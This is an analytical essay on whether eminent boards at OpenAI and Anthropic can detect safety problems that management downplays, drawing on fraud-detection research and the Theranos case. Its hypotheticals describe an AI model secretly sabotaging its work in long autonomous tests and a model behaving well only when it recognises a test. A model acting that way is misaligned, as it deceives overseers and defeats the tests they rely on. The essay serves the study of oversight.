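# Can Prestigious Boards Oversee Frontier AI Companies?

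## What a board does and how misconduct comes to light

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. The board chooses the chief executive, monitors their work and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other managers run the company from day to day. In an account of its own governance, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, says that stockholders usually elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and that companies often pay directors in stock so that directors gain and lose along with stockholders.

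Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and many of their board members are eminent people from finance, government and business. Whether these boards could find a safety problem that management plays down depends partly on how boards work in general and partly on who tends to find out when a company is hiding something.

### Part-time overseers

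Most directors of large companies are outside directors, who do not work for the company. They attend meetings, read papers that management has prepared, and do much of the detailed work in committees: an audit committee for the accounts, a compensation committee for executives' pay, and a nominating committee for new directors. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015), in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*, note that the vast majority of outside directors have their main responsibilities elsewhere and know much less about the company than its managers do. Even a well-meaning chief executive sends the board a heavily condensed account of events, partly to spare busy people and partly because that is normal business practice.

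Directors watch management, which researchers call monitoring, but they also give advice, make introductions and lend the company their reputations. Companies often recruit them for these other contributions. A director can monitor and advise at the same time, for example by saying that the price of an acquisition looks high and suggesting someone who could check it. But monitoring is the unpleasant part of the job. A director has to ask about a problem, ask again if the answer is inadequate, find out what the other directors think, and then get the whole board to deal with it, which means extra meetings.

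Researchers are mostly pessimistic about how well boards monitor companies. *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*, an FM magazine article based on the paper "Are Boards Designed to Fail?", identifies ten barriers to board monitoring from a review of almost 300 research articles. But Hambrick and colleagues point out that directors have an advantage over journalists and investors, who watch from a distance and often raise the alarm late. Directors see the company up close and can sometimes prevent misconduct.

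### The extra layers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in a given decision, but Anthropic concedes that it does not make them answerable to the public.

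The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's company board and owns a large stake in the company. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's own board, oversees safety and security across OpenAI and can halt the release of a model.

In addition to its board, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a number of directors that grows over time. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were among the lawyers that drew up the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that these shares are worth very little as an investment. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees now make up a majority of the board. The trustees choose directors and give advice, while the directors oversee management. Anthropic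 went public in November 2026, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, so outside investors can now buy shares in the company but do not choose most of its directors.

These bodies do much of their oversight through a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for (such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer networks) and what it does when a model has them. A framework turns the vague question of whether a model is safe into specific tests. Someone inside the company then has to write up the results for the board.

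### Committing, detecting, responding

Misconduct has three stages: someone commits it, someone detects it, and someone responds. A board can do well at one stage and badly at another. For a board, detection means learning of the misconduct in time to act, and a response might be correcting the accounts, firing an executive or holding back a product. A board that hears about a failed safety test and approves the release anyway has detected the problem but responded badly, while a board that never hears about the test has failed at detection, even if it might have acted on the result.

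Researchers have great trouble keeping committing and detecting apart. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2023) that "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught." With two co-authors he has put the difficulty into one line of probability. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, write it roughly like this:

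Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught, given fraud)

Researchers want to know the left side, the share of companies that commit fraud, but they can count only the companies that got caught. They do not know the last term, the chance that a fraud is discovered. Suppose 3% of companies have a known fraud. If every fraud is discovered, then 3% of companies committed one, but if only a third are discovered, 9% did.

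A low count of known frauds can mean either clean conduct or weak detection. If companies with famous directors turn out to have fewer known frauds, those directors may be keeping managers honest. It may also be that nobody on the board noticed anything, and outsiders trusted the names and did not look very hard.

### Who exposes fraud

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the same three economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, asked who detects fraud. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and excluded those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, along with a few others that did not look like fraud by management. That left 216 cases. Nearly all such suits settle before a verdict, so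 strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

For each case, the researchers searched about 800 news articles to identify who first brought the misconduct to light. This was not always the person who became famous for it. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider the press called the whistleblower. They also credited short sellers, investors who bet on a falling share price, wherever such bets had jumped in the months before the news broke.

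| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of all 216 | Share of the 152 not exposed by management or the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management or the board | 64 | 29.6% | – |
| Employees | 26 | 12.0% | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 10.2% | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| News media | 20 | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 7.4% | 10.5% |
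| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Many different parties help bring misconduct to light. Auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to look for it, together detect about one case in eight.

The 30% in the top row covers both managers and directors, and Dyck and colleagues give no separate figure for boards. They report that the vast majority of these cases came with a change of managers or with a financial crisis that forced a restructuring. The row would include a new chief executive who opens the books and announces what the old one did. It would also include a board that uncovered a fraud on its own while the old management was still in place and business was good, but such cases can only be a small part of the 30%.

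Boards may do better than this evidence suggests, because a problem they catch early and have fixed quietly never reaches the newspapers or enters the sample. Dyck and colleagues say their figure must vastly understate what companies prevent and correct from inside. The results also depend on which companies are studied. Other researchers, using samples of mostly smaller companies, have found that the company itself brought between 49% and 71% of cases to light, although these figures again count directors together with managers. Hambrick and colleagues are more critical of boards. They cite a study in which journalists were the first to uncover 29% of major frauds, and they ask why directors could not have spotted what reporters worked out from public sources.

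People who expose fraud tend to find the evidence in their ordinary work and to have some reason to speak. One reason is money, since the law gives whistleblowers 15 to 30% of what the US government recovers from a company that defrauded it. These cases are most common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds that were revealed by someone other than management or the board, compared with 14% in other industries, though there were only 17 healthcare cases. Without a reward, exposing fraud mostly hurts the person who does it. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities cut back. Auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client half the time, compared with a normal turnover rate of about 5%.

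These findings apply only partly to AI safety. Analysts, short sellers and auditors rely largely on financial accounts and share prices, whereas evidence that a model behaves dangerously is mostly in the developer's internal test records, which many of the groups that uncover fraud cannot see. The sample also consists entirely of shareholder lawsuits, so it would never have included a problem that threatened the public without hurting the share price. Both points suggest that detection depends more on employees and the board in AI than it does in accounting.

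### How much stays hidden

Dyck and colleagues estimated the chance that a fraud comes to light by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies before it collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies had to find new auditors, who had every reason to be suspicious, while reporters and short sellers searched the same companies for the next Enron. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before November 2001. The people committing them could not have foreseen the new scrutiny, so it could expose these frauds but could not have deterred them.

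The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. F is that likelihood, d is the chance that a fraud is exposed in normal times, and s is the chance that it is exposed under the heavy scrutiny. Known frauds then turn up at a rate of F × d among ordinary companies and F × s among Andersen's old clients. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels F and leaves d ÷ s. If the scrutiny had exposed every fraud, s would be 1 and the ratio would equal d. It surely missed some, so s is below 1 and the true d is lower than the ratio.

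Estimates of the share of frauds that come to light range from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on what counts as fraud. The best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means about two frauds in three stay hidden. On that basis, around 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). Material accounting errors that go beyond clerical slips are far more common, at 41% of companies.

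The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than those of its rivals. If they were worse, a larger share of fraud comes to light than the estimate implies. Earlier studies support the assumption, having found no such difference between Andersen's clients and similar companies. No comparable experiment exists for AI developers. But the accounts of listed companies have to pass an outside audit every year, under detailed rules, and most fraud in them still seems to go unnoticed. It would be optimistic to expect misconduct to be detected more often in safety tests that a company designs, runs and reports itself.

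### What fraud examiners find

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition of its Report to the Nations, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of those tips. Internal audit, a unit inside the company that checks its controls and should report to the board, found 15%. Managers' own reviews found 13%, and external auditors found about 2%. The typical fraud had lasted a year when it was discovered.

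Boards are not listed among the detection methods. A fraud that directors found unaided would presumably count as "other", which accounts for 5% of cases. Yet 69% of the organisations had an independent audit committee when the fraud took place. Directors mostly learned of a fraud after someone else had discovered it. The board heard about the discovery in 25% of cases and management in 64%.

These numbers are limited evidence about boards. In 90% of the cases, someone stole from the employer or misused its property, with a median loss of $104,000. Directors of a large company can't be expected to catch a padded expense claim, and management usually wants to catch it too. Fraud in the financial statements, where managers may be the ones misleading the board, made up only 6% of cases, though the median loss was $1 million. The sample also includes only cases that members chose to report. The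 finding most likely to hold for AI companies is that problems come to light largely because someone who knows about them tells someone else. Whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a hotline most often told their direct supervisor (32%), who is far below board level.

### Downplaying

When a company commits fraud by overstating its revenue, accounting standards determine the correct figure. But someone can downplay a safety problem to the board without breaking a rule. Downplaying means presenting a known problem as smaller, rarer or better controlled than the evidence shows, and it need not involve a false statement.

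A hypothetical company runs a new model through 1,000 tests to see whether it will secretly sabotage its work. The model does so in 2 of 960 short tests. In 40 long tests, where it works alone for hours, it does so 12 times, or 30%. Someone preparing a slide for the board combines the results and writes "sabotage rate: 1.4%". The figure is correct, but it gives a director no reason to ask about the long tests, even if customers plan to have the model work alone for hours. Whoever made the slide may have meant well and combined the results because boards like short slides.

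Commentators already publicly accuse AI companies of something similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's filing for future investors was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and only briefly mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. This is one reader's judgement of a public filing, and it doesn't show what Anthropic's directors see.

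### The sceptical argument

Sceptics of eminent boards can draw on a theory that Hambrick and colleagues proposed for others to test. It holds that a director is likely to monitor well only if they have all four of these qualities: independence from management, relevant expertise, enough time and attention, and the motivation to challenge management. They argue that having different directors supply different qualities is not enough, because a director who has time but cannot follow the subject will not catch much, and neither will an expert who has not read the board papers.

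The sceptic applies it to prestige directors, meaning those chosen largely for public standing earned in a field other than the company's core technology or its risks.

1. A board detects a problem that management downplays only if evidence of the problem reaches the board, and some director has the time to read it, the knowledge to understand it and the willingness to press management about it.
2. Management prepares most of what a board sees, so evidence of a downplayed problem will arrive in weakened form, or not at all, unless a director goes looking for it.
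3. Prestige directors are weak on these counts. They have demanding careers elsewhere, they learned their trade in other fields, and they have little to gain from a quarrel with the chief executive.
4. On a prestige-heavy board, few or none of the other directors make up for this.
5. Therefore prestige-heavy boards will usually miss safety problems that management downplays.

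## Prestige: what eminent directors add and what they do not

The sceptic's argument assumes that eminent directors know little about AI and are reluctant to fight, and that few of their colleagues make up for this. The careers of these boards' members mostly support the claim about knowledge. The claim about reluctance is less certain, because a chief executive may find it harder to dismiss someone eminent.

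### Prestige, expertise, fame and integrity

Prestige is the respect a person receives for the offices they have held and the honours they have won. Researchers usually measure it by counting things such as seats on other boards and degrees from elite universities. Prestige is distinct from expertise, fame and integrity. Expertise is the ability to judge work in a particular field, fame is how widely a person is known, and integrity is the willingness to do the right thing when it requires sacrifice.

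Prestige, fame and expertise often go together, but not always. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026, shared in a major physics prize for the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He has great prestige among scientists but little fame. A junior engineer who runs a developer's sabotage tests may have no prestige but be the only person at the company who understands a worrying result.

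Outsiders can check a director's prestige quickly, but expertise and integrity are harder for them to judge, so they tend to infer both from prestige. Sometimes this is reasonable, since a Nobel Prize in economics is excellent evidence that someone understands economics. It is much weaker evidence that they can interpret a safety test of an AI model, and it hardly bears on whether they would embarrass a chief executive they like.

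### Why companies want it

Investors cannot inspect a company from the inside, so if someone with a reputation to protect joins its board, they may assume that this person has looked around and found nothing alarming. Economists call this certification, and it is most valuable to a company about to sell shares to the public. *Puttin' on the Ritz* (Chen, Hambrick and Pollock, 2008) studies young companies that hurried to recruit prestigious executives and directors shortly before going public, and treats this as a way to make up for a lack of standing before the offering.

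In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two bank chief executives were joining both of OpenAI's boards: David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of BNY, an American bank more than 240 years old. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as the clearest sign so far in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing for a stock market listing, perhaps in 2027. This is a reporter's inference, but it fits OpenAI's explanation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be valuable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. The announcement mentions disciplined governance and responsible deployment, but not safety.

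Anthropic similarly added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, to its board nine months before its own listing. Liddell had played a key role in taking General Motors public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

Liddell was also a senior official in the first Trump administration, and eminent directors can help a company gain access to government officials. Investors seem to value this. *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2009) found that share prices tended to rise when large American companies announced that they were nominating a politically connected director.

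Prestige can also calm the public. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined Anthropic's trust in July 2026. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) described him as a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. His name makes an unfamiliar arrangement look more serious, whether or not it works.

Companies can appoint eminent directors in good faith, because such people give good advice. Anthropic, for example, said it expected Bernanke to help it anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies, a subject he is unusually qualified to discuss. But helping a company with its economic research is a different job from checking whether its managers are hiding a failed test.

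### Who sits on the boards

The table below lists the members as of December 2026, based on announced arrivals and departures. For OpenAI, the year is when the person joined or last returned to an OpenAI board. In many cases, that was before the company took its present form in October 2025.

| Body | Member | Main career | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, both boards | Bret Taylor (chair) | Software executive, former co-chief executive of Salesforce | 2023 |
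| | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2024 (returned) |
| | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | 2018 |
| | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | 2024 |
| | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | 2024 |
| | Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | 2024 |
| | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | 2025 |
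| | David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | 2026 |
| | Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation board only | Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning | 2024 |
| | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2026 |
| Anthropic board | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, AI researcher | 2021 |
| | Daniela Amodei (chair) | President of Anthropic | 2021 |
| | Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor | 2023 |
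| | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | 2025 |
| | Chris Liddell | Corporate finance chief, White House official | 2026 |
| | Vas Narasimhan | Physician, chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | 2026 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of a global health charity | 2023 |
| | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of a national security think tank | 2025 |
| | Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | 2026 |
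| | Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist, former dean of science at Harvard | 2026 |

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported on 7 October that one of those four was empty because Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, had resigned in May. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan hold the other three. The trust's appointees therefore made up half of the sitting directors, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. The trust also had a vacancy, because the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to take a senior job at Anthropic (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

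Eighteen people remain after excluding Altman and the Amodeis, who run the companies they help to oversee. The next table sorts them by the field in which they spent most of their careers or became well known. "Management" includes running a charity.

| Main field | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group (the company) | Anthropic board | Trust | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
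| Government and policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Management | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Machine learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

Some of these labels are debatable. Liddell, listed under finance, could as easily go under government or management, and Bernanke spent more than two decades as an academic before he entered government. But no reasonable relabelling changes the main result: 15 of the 18 come from finance, government or management, and no voting outside director on either company's board made a career in machine learning or AI safety. The two specialists, Kolter and Christiano, sit on the Foundation's board.

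Surprisingly, no current member of Anthropic's trust is known mainly for AI safety work, although Christiano was a trustee until 2024. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as people with "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which is a fair description of its members.

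Still, some of the 15 bring more than prestige. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, where the job was to consider how much other people's optimism might cost the bank. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He has spent years in an industry where companies must prove to a sceptical regulator that a product is safe before they can sell it. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that gives the US government independent advice on defence and technology. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he also helped Harvard staff get access to AI models, including Claude. None of this is AI safety work, but people with such backgrounds may be able to recognise a weak safety case.

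The other large American developers are older or more diversified companies, and AI is only part of what their boards oversee. In recent years Alphabet's board has included eminent scientists such as the computer scientist John Hennessy and the chemist Frances Arnold, alongside financiers and investors. Meta's has consisted largely of technology founders, investors and executives. Microsoft's has leaned towards chief executives and finance chiefs of other large companies. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has long drawn its directors from its management and investors.

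### Theranos

Theranos is the usual warning about eminent boards. Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company in 2003, at age 19, and said its small machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, but they could not. According to the SEC's 2018 fraud complaint, the company's own analyser could do only a small number of tests, and Theranos ran the vast majority of patient tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Investors put in more than $700 million and valued the company at $9 billion at its peak. It closed in 2018, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

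In 2014 Theranos had ten outside directors:

- George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former secretaries of state
- William Perry, a former secretary of defense
- Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, former senators
- James Mattis, a retired Marine general, and Gary Roughead, a retired admiral
- Richard Kovacevich, a former chief executive of the bank Wells Fargo
- Riley Bechtel, chairman of the engineering company Bechtel
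- William Foege, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

Holmes and her deputy, Sunny Balwani, held the other two seats. Shultz was 90 when he joined in 2011, and several later recruits knew him through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

The Theranos board did have medical expertise, though people often say it had none. Frist was a heart and lung transplant surgeon before he entered politics, and Foege is an epidemiologist who helped to eradicate smallpox. But the board lacked someone who had run a clinical laboratory or built a testing device, and who would have known to ask which machine produced which result. A surgeon can read blood tests every day without knowing how the analyser works. Similarly, a director of an AI company may have used the product, managed programmers and even written software without ever having designed a test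 for deception.

The directors also did little to check Theranos's claims. After the scandal broke, two of them testified that they had not looked into whether its technology worked as claimed. Mattis testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that he had assumed Theranos was using its own devices and had relied on Holmes for what he knew. A director with no scientific training could have asked for a list of the tests and the machine that performed each one.

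One director heard a warning from his own family. Shultz's grandson Tyler, a young biology graduate, went to work at Theranos in 2013, saw that its devices were unreliable and resigned the next year. He told his grandfather, who was one of the most respected people in America. But Shultz admired Holmes, the chief executive, and trusted her over a relative who had worked in her laboratory. Tyler, who had seen the evidence but had no standing, then became a source for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who exposed the company in October 2015.

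The company's earlier and far less famous directors had done better. With the help of a tip, they detected a problem, which the famous board that replaced them never did, but they then failed to respond to it. Carreyrou tells the story in *Bad Blood* (2018). In 2007 Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, kept asking about commercial deals that never seemed to materialise, until the chairman told him that Holmes wanted him off the board. The following year two senior employees told another director that the company's revenue forecasts were badly inflated. The board investigated and decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it in a meeting of about two hours. The two employees soon lost their jobs.

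The difference between the two boards may have causes other than fame. Investors and software executives can judge revenue forecasts more easily than blood tests. The boards also had different powers. According to Carreyrou, a change to the share structure in December 2013 gave Holmes 99.7% of the votes, so the directors could not form a quorum without her. A director who can't win a vote has less reason to look for problems, though any of the ten could still have asked a question or resigned in public. No single person at Anthropic or OpenAI has this much formal power. Anthropic's seven co-founders share 50.1% of the general vote, but as Zinner explains, that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. Inside Philanthropy notes that the OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time.

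Theranos is also a single case, and people remember it because it went so wrong. Plenty of companies have had former cabinet secretaries on the board and committed no fraud. The case shows that ten eminent people, two of them doctors, can serve on a board for years without discovering a fraud, but we can't tell from it whether ten obscure people would have done better.

The Theranos case does show how certification can backfire. If outsiders see Kissinger and Mattis on the board and conclude that someone must have checked the company's claims, while the directors assume that investors and partners have, nobody may have checked them. According to the SEC's complaint, Theranos falsely claimed that the US military was using its devices on the battlefield in Afghanistan. Having a former defense secretary, a general and an admiral on the board made this easy for investors to believe. Those directors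 were also well placed to recognize that the claim was false, if anyone had shown them what investors were being told.

### Standing as a weapon

*Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2014) provides the best evidence in favour of prestige. American regulators had pressed companies to put financial experts on their audit committees. The researchers suspected that expertise would not be enough, because when a committee and a chief executive disagree about an accounting choice, each side's standing affects who gives way. They therefore measured each audit committee's status relative to that of the company's managers.

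The study used two signs of earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits look better or smoother than they are. The signs were accounting irregularities that had come to light and abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on estimates instead of cash received, such as how many customers will never pay. They are abnormal when a statistical model of the company's ordinary business cannot explain them. The two signs were less common where the audit committee had both financial expertise and high status relative to management.

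The second measure, abnormal accruals, is important because researchers calculate it from published accounts, so it does not depend on anyone having been caught, as a count of known frauds does. It is noisy, though, and an unusual accrual can be honest. The direction of cause is also unclear, since experts with a reputation to protect may prefer to join companies whose accounts are already accurate.

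The study suggests a risk in replacing the bankers with AI researchers. Badolato and colleagues found that regulatory pressure for expertise and independence had lowered the status of audit committees relative to management. Companies had found people who could read the accounts but whom the chief executive could more easily ignore. AI boards could lose status in the same way. Altman and Dario Amodei are among the best-known executives in the world, and both have spent years thinking about their technology. Either would find it easier to talk over a little-known researcher than a former chair of the Federal Reserve. If the researcher called a test result alarming, the executive might fluently explain why it was not, in front of colleagues who could not tell who was right.

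But a high-status director still needs expertise. The result was about committees that had both expertise and status, so it is not evidence that status works on its own. In AI safety, the equivalent of a financial expert would be someone who understands dangerous-capability tests, and few directors on these boards do. Accounting experts can also point to the published standard a company is breaking. There are fewer agreed standards for reporting a sabotage test, so boardroom arguments about one may depend more on personal authority than they do in accounting. That would make a director's status more valuable, but also more dangerous if the director is wrong.

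Prestige can also help after a problem has come to light. If an unknown director resigns in protest, the company can say that she wanted to spend more time on other projects, but if Bernanke resigned and explained why, newspapers around the world would report it the same day. Management knows this, so an eminent director can use the threat of resignation without having to carry it out. To do so, the director must first find out about a problem worth resigning over.

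### Who has most to lose

Defenders of eminent boards often argue that famous directors will be careful because they have the most to lose. These directors do have something to lose, but it is rarely money. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 American cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets. Insurers or the companies nearly always paid.

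The larger penalty is to reputation. *Financial Fraud, Director Reputation, and Shareholder Wealth* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2007) followed outside directors of companies that shareholders had sued for fraud. The directors left those companies' boards at a normal rate, but they lost a significant number of seats on other boards. They lost more seats when the alleged fraud was severe and when they had more responsibility for monitoring fraud. The other companies where they were directors fell in value when the lawsuit was filed and rose when the director left.

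Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, found a similar penalty at 409 companies that had restated their accounts (corrected figures already published). Where the correction lowered profits, 48% of directors left within three years, compared with 33% at companies that had performed about as badly without restating. Those directors also left a quarter of their seats on other boards. The two studies differ on whether directors lose their seats at the company in trouble, but both show a penalty at other companies.

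Whether having more reputation to lose makes a director more likely to investigate depends on what happens to directors who don't. Suppose a company has a hidden problem, and investigating it would cause a director 1 unit of trouble, in time and in bad feeling with the chief executive. If she leaves it alone and it comes out anyway, she loses 10 units of reputation. From a purely selfish point of view, she should investigate if the chance of exposure is above 1 in 10. An eminent director with 30 units to lose should investigate if the chance is above 1 in 30. So far, the defenders of prestigious boards are right that eminent directors have more reason to investigate.

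Now suppose that the public forgives nine-tenths of the loss if a director can say that management deceived her. The eminent director then stands to lose only 3, and investigating is worthwhile for her only if the chance of exposure is above 1 in 3. Dyck and colleagues think accounting frauds come to light about that often, so she is roughly indifferent between investigating and not. If the problem is too large to fix quietly, a selfish director with a great reputation might prefer not to know about it, because finding it turns a possible scandal into a certain one with her name attached.

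Many directors have a conscience and are not simply calculating, but researchers have found that prestige can make them both more diligent and more reluctant to leave. In *Independent Director Incentives*, Masulis and Mobbs (2014) found that people who sat on several boards worked harder for the more prestigious ones. When a company rose in a director's personal ranking, the director attended more of its meetings. Boards were also quicker to force out a chief executive after poor results when more of their members regarded them as prestigious. This is encouraging for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards are among the most prestigious in 2026. However, directors can attend meetings and react to bad results without uncovering hidden ones. The study also found that directors were reluctant to give up their prestigious seats even when the company did badly, and a director who badly wants to stay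 may hesitate to start a quarrel with the rest of the board.

Directors can also protect their reputations by leaving before bad news comes out. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) found in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* that after independent directors resigned unexpectedly, their companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their accounts or face a fraud lawsuit. Some of these directors may have tried to fix the problem and failed. But the pattern is also consistent with directors sensing trouble and leaving quietly, which protects them but leaves the company with one fewer person who suspected something was wrong.

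The reputational penalty may also be weakest for the most eminent people. Fich and Shivdasani counted lost board seats, which matter to people who make a living as directors. A Nobel laureate or a sitting bank chief executive earned their standing elsewhere and can keep most of it after losing a board seat. Mattis was still on the Theranos board when the *Journal* exposed the company, and 15 months later the Senate confirmed him as secretary of defense by 98 votes to 1. This is only one case, but it makes it harder to convince other directors of a troubled company that ignorance will ruin them.

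For AI companies, then, much depends on whether directors can excuse themselves by saying "management never told me." Fich and Shivdasani's finding that directors with more responsibility for monitoring were penalized more heavily suggests that this excuse works less well for someone whose job was to know. A named director with a written duty to review a model's test results before release would have trouble using it, and an eminent director would have more reason than most to read the results.

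## Expertise: whether directors can recognise a safety problem

A director with a written duty to review a model's test results will probably read them, but she may not know enough to notice a problem. Someone who can spot an inflated revenue figure in minutes may have no idea whether a sabotage test was any good.

### Four kinds of expertise

Financial expertise is the ability to read a company's accounts and judge its investments. Industry expertise comes from having run or overseen another company in the same business. At an AI developer, technical expertise means knowing how engineers build, train and test machine learning models. Risk expertise means knowing how systems fail and what it takes to show that one is safe. AI safety researchers have it, as do safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

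The table gives hypothetical examples of problems that each kind of expert would probably catch or miss.

| Expertise | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Management says safety spending has tripled, but most of the increase is existing security staff moved to a new budget line | A model behaves well in tests only because it can tell a test from real use |
| Industry | Management reports "no serious problems found", but the launch date left testers four days for a month's work | A weak test looks normal because every developer uses it |
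| Technical | A model scores well on a safety test whose questions had leaked into its training data | A safety plan works only if tired staff respond to every alarm within minutes |
| Risk | Three "independent" safeguards all stop working if one monitoring system fails | A contract makes any delay to the release very expensive, so managers badly want the model to pass |

In practice the categories overlap. The slide described earlier gave a sabotage rate of 1.4%, but the rate in long tests was 30%. An AI safety researcher would ask for the breakdown, and so might a banker who has seen a healthy average conceal one terrible group of loans. Most AI safety researchers also know a good deal about machine learning. Machine learning experts are less likely to know about safety, since someone can spend a career making models more capable without studying how they might deceive a tester.

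### What accountants on the board achieve

The best evidence that expertise helps comes from company accounts. Agrawal and Chadha's *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2003; final version 2005) matched each of 159 American companies that had restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not.

Only 18% of the restating companies had an independent director with a background in accounting or corporate finance, compared with 44% of the others. On audit committees the figures were 15% and 33%. Independence alone made no difference, since independent directors made up about 71% of the typical board in both groups.

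The gap remained large after the researchers allowed for company size and profitability. Suppose two companies are otherwise alike, but only one has a financial expert on its board and only one has restated its earnings. The study's estimate implies a chance of about 20% that the company with the expert is the one that restated, compared with 50% if expertise were irrelevant.

Well-run companies might be both more likely to recruit accountants and less likely to get their accounts wrong. Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with experts had not been more profitable, but profit is a crude measure of how well a company is run. Fewer restatements could also mean that problems went undetected or were covered up. The researchers thought a cover-up unlikely, because independent directors have little to gain from one and a lot to lose. They also assumed that serious accounting problems eventually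 come out on their own, which is too optimistic if two in three frauds stay hidden, as Dyck and colleagues estimate.

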